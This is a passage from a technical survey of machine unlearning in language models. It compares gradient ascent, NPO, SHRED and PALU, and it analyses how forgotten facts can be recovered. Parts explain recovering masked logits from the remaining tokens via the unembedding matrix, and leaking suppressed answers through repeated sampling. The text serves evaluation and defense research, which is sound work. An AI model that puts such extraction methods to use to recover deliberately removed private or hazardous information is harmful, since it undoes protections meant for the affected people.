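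Gradient ascent keeps applying that pressure. The factor $1 - p_t$ grows from 0.2 to nearly 1 as "doctor" disappears, so the push on its logit becomes five times as strong. NPO multiplies the gradient by

$$\frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

where $r$ is the probability of the whole answer divided by its probability in the original model, and β is a setting. The factor is 1 at the start. If each token of a 20-token answer becomes ten times less likely, $r$ is 10⁻²⁰, and with β = 0.1 the factor is only 0.02. This could explain why their NPO model stopped at the first stage in the example.

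The original Gemma 2 2B model had one dominant token, and suppressing it spread probability more evenly over unrelated tokens. The equations allow this, although it looks like the opposite of squeezing. If 100 alternatives each start at 0.0001 and the top token holds the rest, removing the top token raises each alternative to 0.01. Gradient ascent favours the runner-up only if it is clearly ahead of the other alternatives.

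The second stage is common in the outputs. When asked how fans could contact an invented author, the original model gave an email address and a street address, while the gradient-ascent and NPO models both repeated the word "at" over and over. So NPO's weaker push doesn't reliably prevent a collapse.

The overall scores for Llama 2 on KnowUnDo are consistent with this example. The forgetting rate is the share of answers that contain less than 30% of the key entities or contradict the correct answer. The metric matches entities by meaning, so a simple synonym shouldn't count as forgetting. GPT-4o rates fluency from 1 to 5.

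| Model | Forgetting rate | Fluency on forget-set questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.02 | 4.90 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| NPO, with ordinary training on the retain set | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| NPO, with a KL penalty on the retain set | 0.82 | 4.65 |

Training for the first two unlearned models also used the retain set and updated only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. These models rarely reveal the facts, but only because they rarely write anything readable. The last model remains fluent but fails the forgetting test on 18% of questions. The score doesn't distinguish between synonyms, partial answers and the original wording, so it can't confirm Zhai and colleagues' explanation. But it suggests that substitution is a greater danger in models that can still form a sensible answer.

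Suppression can make a model collapse into predictions that are more confident than before but meaningless. *Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. When asked how the invented author Elvin Mammadov had contributed to fiction, the original model put a probability of 0.85 on sensitive content. After gradient ascent, the model repeated "the", with a probability of 0.93 on that single token.

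Simple renormalization is unlikely to explain the peak at "the". If both figures described the same position and one token held the 0.85, "the" would have needed 0.14 of the remaining 0.15 before training. Squeezing could produce such a peak even if "the" started with a lower probability. Repetition could too, because a model that has just written "the the the" often predicts another "the".

Which meaningless token becomes most likely seems to depend on the details of training. Xu, Zhao and colleagues asked the same question about Mammadov and started from the same published Llama 2 model. Their gradient-ascent model repeated a dollar sign and a question mark, and their NPO model produced line breaks. Cong and colleagues found that their NPO model still revealed sensitive details. The two teams used different versions of both methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that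 you can't predict where the probability will go from the method's name alone.

Cong and colleagues also argue that methods that suppress only selected tokens leave a fact recoverable through aliases, paraphrases and related attributes. One such method, selective unlearning, had a forgetting rate of 0.68 on TOFU and 0.61 on KnowUnDo in their tests. Those results fit the argument but don't establish it, because a model that kept the original answer would also score badly.

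### Suppressing the whole group of likely tokens

If the runner-up is the problem, one solution is to suppress it along with the correct token. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) can suppress the correct token alone or both together. It trains a copy of the model to match an edited version of the original model's predictions. The edits apply only to the half of each text's tokens that the original model found hardest to predict, on the theory that these carry names, dates and other specific facts. For the remaining tokens, the copy learns to match the original's unedited predictions.

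The first version deletes only the memorized token from the target distribution and rescales the rest. This is the formula from the start of the section, so the training target gives "physician" a probability of 0.60. Training can stop once the copy matches the target, whereas gradient ascent has no such endpoint. The fixed-ratio assumption holds at that endpoint by design.

The second version is for cases where paraphrases must be removed too. It also deletes the nucleus, the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. In the example, "doctor" and "physician" add up to 0.92, so the target contains neither. "Nurse" rises to 0.625 and "surgeon" to 0.375. This removes the closest synonym, although "surgeon" still implies that the father was a doctor.

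The nucleus gives less protection when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token. Suppose "doctor" has a probability of 0.95 and "physician" has 0.03. The nucleus then contains only "doctor", the two versions become identical, and the target gives "physician" 0.03 / 0.05, which is again 0.60. This is most likely to happen with strongly memorized facts. A fixed number of tokens, as in PALU, would still include the synonym.

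The published loss can't be exactly the one that produced the results. As written, it compares the copy with the target only on the tokens that the target keeps, after rescaling each model's probabilities to sum to 1 over those tokens. The untrained copy already matches the target there, so the loss would start at zero and the memorized token's probability would never fall. The trained models do forget, so the code presumably includes the deleted token in the comparison. If "doctor" had a probability of 0.80, the loss would then start at −log(0.20), or 1.61.

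Hu and colleagues report good overall results for SHRED. On the news articles in MUSE, verbatim overlap fell from 0.584 to 0.202, close to the retrained model's 0.208. The score on retained material also fell, from 0.552 to 0.389. But the main results have only one row for SHRED, so they don't show how much deleting the nucleus adds. They list as a limitation that choosing between the two versions requires testing.

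One of their examples shows why the choice of tokens matters beyond synonyms. They asked for the birth date of an invented author, Rajeev Majumdar:

| Model | Birth date given |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, and the model before unlearning | June 9, 1951 |
| Retrained without the forget set | August 12, 1971 |
| NPO | April 17, 1951 |
| SHRED | March 25, 1951 |

Hu and colleagues class the NPO and SHRED answers as invented, like the retrained model's answer, but both give the correct year. That could be a lucky guess, and this is only one question, but the models may well have kept the year while changing the day and month. SHRED leaves the easiest half of the tokens unedited, and a model that has memorized the whole date can easily predict the year. If the models did keep the year, the probability moved to a wrong token at one position and stayed on the correct token a few positions later.

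PALU pushes down thousands of tokens together, which should include nearly every synonym and spelling variant. Zhai and colleagues say that each of the K tokens will end up with about 1/K of the group's probability, within an error ε and with confidence 1 − δ. They don't derive values for ε or δ, so their claim describes the result of successful training but doesn't guarantee that training will succeed.

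A low loss doesn't guarantee it either, because the loss is an average over all K tokens. With K = 5,000, a loss of 0.02 could mean that every logit is about 0.14 from the common value, or that 4,999 logits equal that value and "doctor" is 10 points above it. In the second case, "doctor" would still hold 82% of the group's probability. The published answers show that training usually avoids this extreme, at least for greedy decoding, but the average loss alone can't rule it out for a particular fact.

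Even perfect flattening of the top tokens moves probability to the tail. PALU's common value, the average of all the current logits, falls as the top logits fall. If the tail logits stay fixed, the common value settles at their average, and the highest-ranked tail token becomes the most likely. In the genre example with K = 3, the tail logits are 1 and 0, so the logits of "Historical", "Period" and "Romance" settle at 0.5. "Mystery", originally the fourth choice, then has a probability of 0.31, against 0.19 for each of the flattened tokens.

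By the same reasoning, with K = 5,000 the token originally ranked 5,001st would come first. That would hide the fact well, but the output would usually be nonsense. PALU's published answers are mostly more sensible, and "Barbara", from its answer about romance writers, was probably among the original top 5,000. So either training stops before the logits are flat, or the tail moves too. The phrase "a everybody's friend", from another PALU answer, looks more like what full flattening would produce.

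## Can the remaining tokens reveal what was suppressed?

Top-K flattening leaves most of the vocabulary out of its loss, so the logits in the tail might still hold a clue to what was suppressed. But in a real model, one final vector determines every logit at a position, so changing the top logits usually changes the rest. Zhai and colleagues treat the logits as separate numbers when they argue that PALU leaves the relative distances in the tail unaffected.

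### If each logit could move on its own

As an illustration, a model with Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens might give the answer a logit of 20 at some position, while the other logits follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The answer then has a probability of 0.998, and the 123,256 tokens outside the top 5,000 share about 0.08% of the probability.

Now suppose training moves the top 5,000 logits to the mean, 0, and leaves the others alone. If $S$ is the sum of $e^{z}$ over the tail and $c$ is the common value, the tail's share of the probability is

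$$\frac{S}{S + K e^{c}}$$

Here $S$ is about 385,000 and $Ke^c$ is 5,000, so the tail's share rises to about 99%. Each tail token becomes roughly 1,250 times as likely. The answer's probability falls to about 1 in 390,000, and about 59,000 tail tokens are more likely than the answer.

After perfect flattening, nearly all the output would therefore be low-ranked tokens, and any clue in the ratios between their probabilities would show up in ordinary samples.

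This calculation shows what PALU's objective permits, not what trained models do, since PALU's published answers are mostly readable.

The result also depends on the common value. Zhai and colleagues tried four choices. One was a uniform distribution, which requires equal logits but doesn't say what value they should share. The other three have definite values in this example:

| Common value | Value in the example | Tail's share after flattening |
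|---|---|---|
| Average of the top K logits | 4.3 | 50% |
| Average of all the original model's logits | 0 | 98.7% |
| Average of all the current model's logits | −0.2, once it settles | 98.9% |

Zhai and colleagues found the uniform target too strict, and instead used the average of all the current logits because it gave the best balance between forgetting and utility. They intend some of the shift towards the tail, since they note that a low enough common value reduces the combined probability of the top-K set. They say this buries the sensitive tokens in the model's background noise. But if the logits moved independently, that background would be the original model's ranking of 123,256 tokens, which would still reflect whatever that model had learned from the forget set.

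### One vector determines every logit

Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both compute their logits from a final vector of 4,096 numbers, far fewer than the number of tokens in either vocabulary, so most combinations of logits are impossible. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied this limit in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* by imagining a table of logits with one row for each possible context and one column for each token. If the final vector has d numbers, the table has a rank of at most d, so d of its columns are enough to build all the others by scaling and adding.

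Yang and colleagues suspected that natural language needs a much higher rank. If so, a model with a short final vector must get some probabilities wrong. They replaced the single softmax with a weighted average of several, which doesn't have this limit. On a standard test of the time, this reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, to 47.69, compared with 51.1 for the best earlier model in their comparison. Most modern language models still use a single softmax.

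These errors make individual tail probabilities hard to interpret. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) uses the bottleneck to explain why discarding unlikely tokens before sampling improves a model's text. The paper proves that if a model never underestimates a log-probability by more than δ, it never overestimates a probability by more than $1 - e^{-\delta}$. With δ = 0.01, discarding tokens with probabilities below 0.01 removes every token that should never appear.

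In one example, GPT-2 XL is given the word "Taylor" to continue and assigns some implausible tokens higher probability than plausible ones. A low-ranked token's score can result from the shape of the unembedding matrix, so one surprising probability in the tail is weak evidence that a model has retained a piece of information.

The same limit makes the tail as a whole very informative. Take a model with a final vector of (3, 1) and four tokens:

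| Token | Row of the matrix | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | (1, 1) | 4 | 0.64 |
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.24 |
| D | (1, −1) | 2 | 0.09 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.03 |

Suppose a mask hides C and A, the two most likely tokens, but someone knows the matrix and can see the logits of B and D. B's logit is 1, and it equals the second number in the vector. D's logit is 2, and it equals the first number minus the second, so the first number must be 3. The vector is therefore (3, 1), which gives the hidden logits, 4 for C and 3 for A.

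*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proves that all of a model's possible outputs lie in a space of at most d dimensions. Anyone who knows that space can calculate the rest of a new output from d of its values.

Someone who sees probabilities instead of logits needs one more token, because softmax gives the same probabilities when every logit shifts by the same amount. In the example, a fifth token with row (−1, 0) would supply the missing equation. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, show that the log-probabilities of d + 1 tokens can encode the whole final vector, as long as the tokens' rows are different enough. In practice they used d + 100 randomly chosen tokens, because some rows are almost combinations of others.

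A mask applied during generation therefore hides the top logits only from people who can't see the others. If it covers the top 5,000 tokens in Llama 3.1, the remaining 123,256 are about 30 times as many as the calculation needs. This is unlikely to be a common way of recovering a fact, because it takes precise probabilities and knowledge of the matrix, and anyone with the model's weights can switch the mask off instead. But since the masked logits can be calculated from the rest, the mask removes no information from the model's scores as a whole.

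Training that changes only the final vector can't reproduce what a mask does. In the example, C's row is the sum of A's and B's rows, so C's logit is always the sum of their logits. If A's logit stays at 3 and B's at 1, C's stays at 4. Because the vocabulary has thousands of other tokens, nearly every token's logit is determined by the others in this way.

This creates a problem for Hu and colleagues' SHRED target, which deletes the memorized token and keeps the other tokens' probabilities in the same proportions. A model can approach this target, but can match it exactly only if training also changes the deleted token's row. Changing that row affects the token at every position in every text.

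### When K exceeds the length of the final vector

Training changes the final vector, so solving the equations afterwards gives the new vector and the suppressed token's new, lower logit, not its old one. A clue to the old logit can survive only if part of the old vector does, and how much can survive depends on whether K is smaller or larger than d.

If K = 1 in the four-token example and training has to lower C's logit from 4 to 2, any vector whose two numbers add up to 2 will do, such as (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). The shortest move from (3, 1) is to (2, 0), which lowers A from 3 to 2 and B from 1 to 0 but leaves D at 2, because D's row is at right angles to C's. If D's logit was a clue to the fact, that clue is still there.

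The move also widens the gap between D and B from 1 to 2, although neither token was in the loss. This contradicts the claim that distances in the tail are unaffected.

With K = 2, training must bring the logits of both C and A to the common value c. Only the vector (c, 0) does this, so D must have a logit of c and B a logit of 0. These values don't depend on what the vector was before training, so at a given c the tail contains no information about the earlier vector.

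The same count applies to real models. With K = 1,000 and a vector of 4,096 numbers, flattening imposes 1,000 equations and leaves at least 3,096 directions in which the vector can vary. With K = 5,000, there are more equations than numbers, so an exact solution, if one exists, is normally the only one and also determines the tail.

PALU's own choice of common value leads to an even stronger result. It requires each of the top K logits to equal the average of all the logits. Writing $w_i$ for a token's row, $\bar w$ for the average row and $h$ for the final vector, the condition is

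$$(w_i - \bar w)\cdot h = 0 \quad \text{for every token } i \text{ in the top-}K \text{ set}$$

A vector of zeros always satisfies this condition, and it is the only vector that does if K is at least d and the rows are varied enough. All the logits are then zero, so every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. Perfectly flattening 5,000 tokens in this way would therefore flatten the whole vocabulary.

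This may explain why Zhai and colleagues gained so little on the 7B model by going from 5,000 tokens to the full vocabulary. They say the gain was small because the tail is irrelevant, but the loss may have been flattening the tail indirectly.

Their results for Llama 2 13B neither confirm nor refute this explanation. That model's final vector has d = 5,120 numbers, but forget quality was the same at K = 5,000, just below d, as at K = 10,000, well above it. Forget quality was lower both at K = 1,000, where many directions stay free, and with the full vocabulary, so the results show no clear threshold at d.

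All of this is derivation, and training only approximates it, for three reasons:

- The KL term pulls against the flattening, because the same weights produce the vectors at ordinary positions.
- Training can change the unembedding matrix as well as the vector.
- Llama models rescale the final vector to a standard size just before computing the logits, so it can't shrink to zero unless training also shrinks the scaling weights that every position shares.

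An approximate solution can have a low loss and still preserve the original ranking of the tokens. Suppose the vector in the four-token example shrinks from (3, 1) to (0.03, 0.01). The logits of C, A, D and B are now 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Each token has a probability of about 0.25, and the entropy is within 0.0001 of its maximum. But C is still the most likely token, so greedy decoding still gives the original answer, and anyone with precise probabilities can still recover the original order.

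At K = 5,000, PALU may remove more from the tail than Zhai and colleagues claim, but it would do so by affecting tokens they say it leaves alone. At K = 1,000, much more of the old vector could remain.

### Do unlikely tokens carry useful information?

The algebra shows that the tail can encode the final vector, but not that anyone can learn much from it in practice. The best-known practical evidence comes from distillation, which trains a small "student" model to copy a larger "teacher". In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean argue that a confident teacher's small probabilities hold much of what it has learned. For example, an image classifier shown a BMW may give "garbage truck" a very small probability, but still a far larger one than it gives "carrot".

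Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Their teacher network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the teacher's probabilities, it made 74. They divided the logits by 20 before applying softmax, which brings the probabilities closer together, so that the small ones would have more influence on training.

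Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student could learn about 3s only from the probability the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. It still classified 877 of the 1,010 test 3s correctly. Most of its mistakes came from generally scoring "3" too low, and after the researchers raised that score by a constant, it classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly.

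This shows that a model can reveal a category through answers it almost never gives. But the teacher could recognize 3s well, and the student learned from its responses to tens of thousands of images. A suppressed fact such as Carmen Montenegro's genre appears at only a few token positions, and the model has been trained to hide it.

Hinton and colleagues also warn that very low logits may be noisy, because ordinary training barely constrains them. A very small student did better with a divisor between 2.5 and 4, which gives the lowest logits less influence.

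In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) looked for traces of earlier words in a language model's next-token probabilities. They replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym and measured how the model's later predictions changed. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions could fall to zero even though the stored probabilities still differed. Since KL divergence gives most weight to likely tokens, much of the remaining trace must have been in the unlikely ones.

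Morris and colleagues also trained a second model to infer the preceding text from one set of next-token probabilities. Given probabilities from Llama 2 7B, it reproduced 27% of the texts exactly. Its accuracy was poor until it had almost the full distribution, and the probabilities of the least likely tokens helped it only slightly more than those of the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

Morris and colleagues' finding seems to conflict with the claim that about 4,100 tokens are enough, probably because their model had learned from complete distributions and performed poorly when values were missing. Nazir and colleagues trained their own model on the log-probabilities of d + 100 random tokens, and it recovered 27.0% of the texts exactly, compared with 26.6% for the method that uses all 32,000. The random selection doesn't test only the tail, since it would include about 13% of the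 top tokens.

The final vector can be just as revealing. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token texts exactly from GPT-2's last layer.

All three studies recover text that the model has just read. The network built its final vector from that text, so traces of it are likely to remain. A fact from training reaches the vector only if the network retrieves it from the weights. If unlearning stops the network from retrieving "historical fiction" when it reads the question, even a perfect reconstruction of the vector won't reveal the fact. If the network still retrieves the fact and only the last step hides it, the remaining tokens could reveal it.

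### Learning a token from its neighbours

Some student models acquire a preference from text that never mentions it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a teacher model told to be obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes develops a preference for cats too. The paper's title refers to a sceptical explanation, that the effect comes from LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a model through a small add-on to its weights.

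Zur and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation based on the tail of the distribution. They suggested that some animal and number tokens are "entangled", so a model that favours owls also becomes slightly more likely to write particular numbers. If so, changing one token's probability would also change the probabilities of apparently unrelated tokens.

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) points out that such a link could mean four different things, and that evidence for one doesn't establish the others:

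- The probabilities of the two tokens rise and fall together.
- Their rows in the unembedding matrix point in similar directions.
- Someone can read the animal from the model's internal state.
- That internal state controls the model's answer.

Other experiments give conflicting evidence on how much of the effect depends on overall token frequencies. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number came first in its answers. In small models from the open Pythia family, this kept 40% to 92% of the effect. But Schrodi and colleagues, as summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), found that the effect depends on rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. Excluding those positions from training removed most of the effect.

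The experiment closest to logit suppression is by Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*. It tests whether a model can learn to favour a token that its training loss leaves out:

1. Madl fine-tuned a teacher to favour one token, such as "seven", in any context.
2. A student, starting as a copy of the original model, learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on random text. The loss ignored "seven" completely.
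3. Madl then measured how likely the student was to write "seven" after ordinary prompts.

The probability of the omitted token rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5 on Pythia-410M, and reached about 0.6 on a model from the Qwen family. We would expect this because the tokens share a final vector. To match the teacher on the other tokens, the student has to move that vector in the same direction, which also raises the logit for "seven". Madl found that one direction of movement explained 99.5% of the variation in how much the logits rose.

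To find which tokens carried the signal, Madl also removed the omitted token's nearest neighbours (the tokens with the most similar rows) from the loss. For "seven", these include "eight", "nine" and "six".

| Neighbours removed from the loss | Final probability of the omitted token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

Removing the same number of random tokens of similar frequency left the probability at 0.49. Madl ran this comparison only once, but other tests support the result. When Madl edited the omitted token's row to remove its overlap with its neighbours' rows, the probability dropped below 0.001. An edit of the same size in random directions had no effect.

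With 100 neighbours removed, about 50,000 tokens remained in the loss. In principle, these are far more than enough to determine the final vector, but the student learned almost nothing about the omitted token from them. This is probably because the training loss weights each token by its probability, so errors on very unlikely tokens barely affect it. Hinton and colleagues noted the same problem, which is why they raised the small probabilities before training on them. Ordinary training may therefore fail in practice to recover information that someone could extract by solving equations.

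Madl also found that when the student saw only the teacher's most likely token at each position, the omitted token still reached 0.51, compared with 0.55 when the student saw the full probabilities. The signal was in which tokens the teacher ranked first, so discarding the far tail wouldn't have blocked it.

These results support part of the case for PALU. Suppressing one token is not enough when its neighbours still reveal it, and a group of 100 can hold nearly all of the usable signal. PALU's top 5,000 would probably include most of those neighbours, although PALU selects tokens by logit rather than by how similar their rows are.

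But Madl's teacher still strongly favored one word in every context, whereas an unlearned fact is relevant to only a few questions, and the model has stopped giving the answer. The effect was also weaker when the student learned from real text with the token deleted. The token's probability rose by 0.15, compared with 0.49 on random text.

### What PALU's probabilities still reveal

None of these experiments used an unlearned model. Zhai and colleagues do report some relevant measurements on theirs, from membership inference tests.

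On the books in MUSE, PALU removed most of the verbatim overlap, but the PrivLeak score hardly changed:

| Model | PrivLeak, News | PrivLeak, Books |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −99.8 | −57.3 |
| PALU | −45.9 | −55.8 |
| Retain model | −4.7 | 8.2 |

The strongly negative score for the books means the PALU model's probabilities still identify them as training data almost as clearly as before. The KL term may be partly responsible, because it keeps the model close to the original at ordinary positions, and the original had memorized the books. If so, PALU actively preserves some of the evidence at the positions it doesn't flatten.

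On TOFU, the probabilities are abnormal in the opposite direction. One test uses only each text's average probability. Its score is the chance that a forgotten answer looks more like training data than an answer the model never saw. For Llama 3.1, the score is 1.00 before unlearning, 0.36 for the retain model and 0.14 for PALU. After PALU, the forgotten answers look less like training data than they would if the model had never learned them. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that PALU prioritizes strong suppression over matching the retain model.

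Such a low probability could itself be a clue. Someone comparing plausible genres for Carmen Montenegro might notice that "Historical" is far less likely than a retain model would make it, and conclude that a developer had suppressed it. With PALU, many other plausible genres should be equally unlikely because they are also among the top 5,000 tokens, so "Historical" would stand out much less than if it alone were suppressed.

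The membership tests can show that the model once learned a text, but not whether the tail reveals a particular answer. Researchers could test that by hiding the top K tokens in both an unlearned model and a retain model, then training the same simple classifier to pick the right answer from each model's tail. Any advantage in accuracy on the unlearned model would reflect residual knowledge. If the argument about K and d is right, that advantage should be larger at K = 1,000 than at K = 5,000.

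## Does the answer return when the model is sampled or asked differently?

A chat user usually can't read the probabilities in the tail, but they can ask the same question many times. If the model gives the suppressed answer with probability $p$ in each sample, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ samples is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose unlearning has lowered the probability of "Historical" to 1%, and "Fantasy" now ranks first. Greedy decoding always writes "Fantasy", but 64 samples have a 47% chance of including "Historical" at least once.

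Decoding settings can prevent the answer from returning in samples. Many systems use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a set total. If the top token, "Fantasy", has a probability of at least 0.2, a top-p of 0.2 leaves no other token to choose, so all 64 samples match the greedy answer. A top-p of 1 keeps every token.

### Counting leaks in repeated samples

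Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, argued that unlearning tests should estimate the probability that a sampled answer leaks the information, instead of checking one greedy answer. They sample n answers to a question, count how many leak, and calculate the highest leak probability consistent with that count. If none leak, the upper limit at 95% confidence is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. So 64 clean answers show only that the leak probability is below about 4.6%, and 1,024 clean answers lower the limit to 0.3%.

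Researchers tested a version of Llama 2 that others had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model appeared to have forgotten under greedy decoding, but sampling produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper limit on how often the model leaked the answer was above 10%, though the true rates could be lower. The experiment did not include a comparison with a model that was never trained on the books.

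Scholten and colleagues also drew 1,024 answers to one TOFU question from models unlearned in different ways. Some models had the same greedy score but very different ranges of sampled scores. However, the answers were scored with ROUGE, which measures shared wording and can give a wrong answer a high score. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) give the example of an answer that wrongly says Carmen Montenegro writes fantasy but scores 0.8 out of 1 because the rest of the sentence is right.

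For TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore use an entailment score. A separate model judges whether the answer implies the correct one and gives it a 1 or a 0. Their main measure, leak@k, is the expected value of the highest score among k sampled answers:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

When scores are only 0 or 1, this is the probability that at least one of the k answers leaks. To estimate it, they draw n answers, with n at least k, and count the c answers that leak. The estimate is

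$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no leak. If one of four answers leaks, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of leak@2 is 0.5. Averaging over every possible group makes the estimate steadier than drawing k answers once. For scores between 0 and 1, the method repeats this calculation at every possible threshold and averages the results.

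Reisizadeh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to forget 20 TOFU authors, then drew 200 answers to each of the 400 questions about them. The methods include several from earlier sections and some new ones:

- GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set.
- NPO+ENT adds an entropy term that Scholten and colleagues proposed.
- BLUR-NPO gives one of the two training goals priority instead of adding them together.
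- LoUK is a method that aims to unlearn without updating many parameters.
- RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own repair.

These are the entailment results with a top-p of 1:

| Model | Greedy | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.343 | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retain model | 0.083 | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.295 | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
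| NPO | 0.190 | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.252 | 0.246 | 0.589 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.095 | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | not given | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 |
| RULE | not given | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Leakage rose steeply with the number of samples for every method except RULE. It also depended heavily on top-p. With a top-p of 0.2, extra samples made almost no difference, even at a temperature of 1. (Temperature divides the logits before softmax, so a low value favours the top tokens.) With a top-p of 1, leakage grew with extra samples even at a temperature of 0.2.

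### How much of the leakage is guessing?

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. But the retain model, which was not trained on the authors in the questions, gives at least one correct answer in 128 tries to 62% of them. BLUR-NPO and LoUK leak less than the retain model.

The paper's opening example has the same problem. A MUSE question asks which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the answer is 669. The NPO model's greedy answer is unrelated text, but at least one of its 64 samples contains "669". At least one of the retrained model's samples does too, although that model never saw the article. A new route number is likely to be close to the old one, so 64 attempts have a good chance of including the correct number.

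The retrained model also produces two other answers from the forget set within 128 samples: that hackers stole 100 gigabytes of data, and that Vodafone planned to cut 11,000 jobs. These are round numbers, so they could be guesses, or an article in the retain set could have mentioned the same facts.

TOFU's forget set also includes questions that a retain model can easily answer. Zhai and colleagues found some whose correct answer is only that no information is available, such as one asking whether the invented author Moshe Ben-David is working on a new book.

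His name is much harder to guess than the bus route, so producing it is much better evidence of residual knowledge. When asked for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a given date, the retain model answers "Amos Golan" even in the worst of 128 samples, while the NPO model produces "Moshe Ben-David". BLUR-NPO produces "Yossi Ben-David", which counts as safe but has the right surname. That could be a remnant of the fact or a guess at a common Israeli surname.

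Subtracting the retain model's score from the others gives a different picture of what greedy tests miss:

| Model | Excess under greedy decoding | Excess in 1 sample | Excess in 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.264 |
| GradDiff | 0.212 | 0.092 | 0.213 |
| NPO | 0.107 | 0.037 | 0.123 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.169 | 0.077 | 0.142 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.012 | −0.060 | −0.070 |

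For most of these models, greedy decoding revealed about as much excess leakage, on average, as drawing 128 samples did. Repeated sampling raises the raw scores mainly because it gives every model more chances to guess the answer.

The average can still hide changes in individual questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues split the questions by whether the greedy answer leaked, and the figures they give match their NPO model. Sampling raised the leak rate from 0% to 10.7% on the 81% of questions where the greedy answer didn't leak, and lowered it from 100% to 62.4% on the other 19%. These changes nearly cancel out in the average.

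A useful comparison would therefore estimate each question's leak rate for both the unlearned model and a retain model, using the same decoding settings. It should also compare these rates directly, because leak@k stops distinguishing models once k is large. Suppose the unlearned model gives the right answer in 10% of samples and the retain model in 2%. The difference in leak@k is 0.08 at k = 1 and 0.54 at k = 16, but it falls back to 0.08 at k = 128, because by then both models are very likely to have produced the answer at least once.

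How often the model gives each wrong answer also matters. The scorer has the correct answer, 669, but a user reading 64 answers doesn't. The user learns very little if 667, 668 and 669 appear equally often, but can reasonably guess 669 if it appears ten times as often as any other number. Frequency matters less when a single appearance is harmful, as with a copyrighted passage, or when someone can check each answer, as with a password.

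The results on the other two benchmarks are harder to interpret without this comparison. On the MUSE news articles, the score is the share of the correct keywords that appear in the best of k answers:

| Model | 1 sample | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| GradDiff | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| RULE | 0.15 | 0.68 |

This comparison leaves out the retrained model, although the examples show that it can guess some of the answers too.

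The third benchmark, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Reisizadeh and colleagues used its biology questions to test RMU, a method that disrupts a model's internal activations instead of its logits. RMU's leak@k rose with k. But each question has four options, so a model that chose at random would have a leak@k of 0.25 at k = 1, 0.68 at k = 4 and 0.99 at k = 16. A rising score therefore doesn't show that the model knows anything.

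They also asked for free-form answers, which are harder to get right by chance. RMU's leakage, as scored by a judge model, rose with k when temperature and top-p were both 1, but there was almost none when both were 0.2. This is better evidence, but it still lacks a comparison with a retain model.

The NPO model leaked little, but its ability to answer was severely damaged. Its multiple-choice score stayed at 26%, close to chance, for every k, and its free-form answers were gibberish. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it 94% of the time, compared with 12% for the original model.

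### Training against sampled answers

RULE uses the model's own leaks to extend the forget set:

1. An ordinary unlearning method, such as GradDiff, trains the model for the first time.
2. The model generates 20 answers to each forget-set question and 5 to each retain-set question.
3. The entailment model picks out the answers that are correct.
4. The correct answers to forget-set questions join the forget set, and the correct answers to retain-set questions join the retain set.
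5. The model trains on both enlarged sets, and the process repeats from step 2, for three rounds in total.

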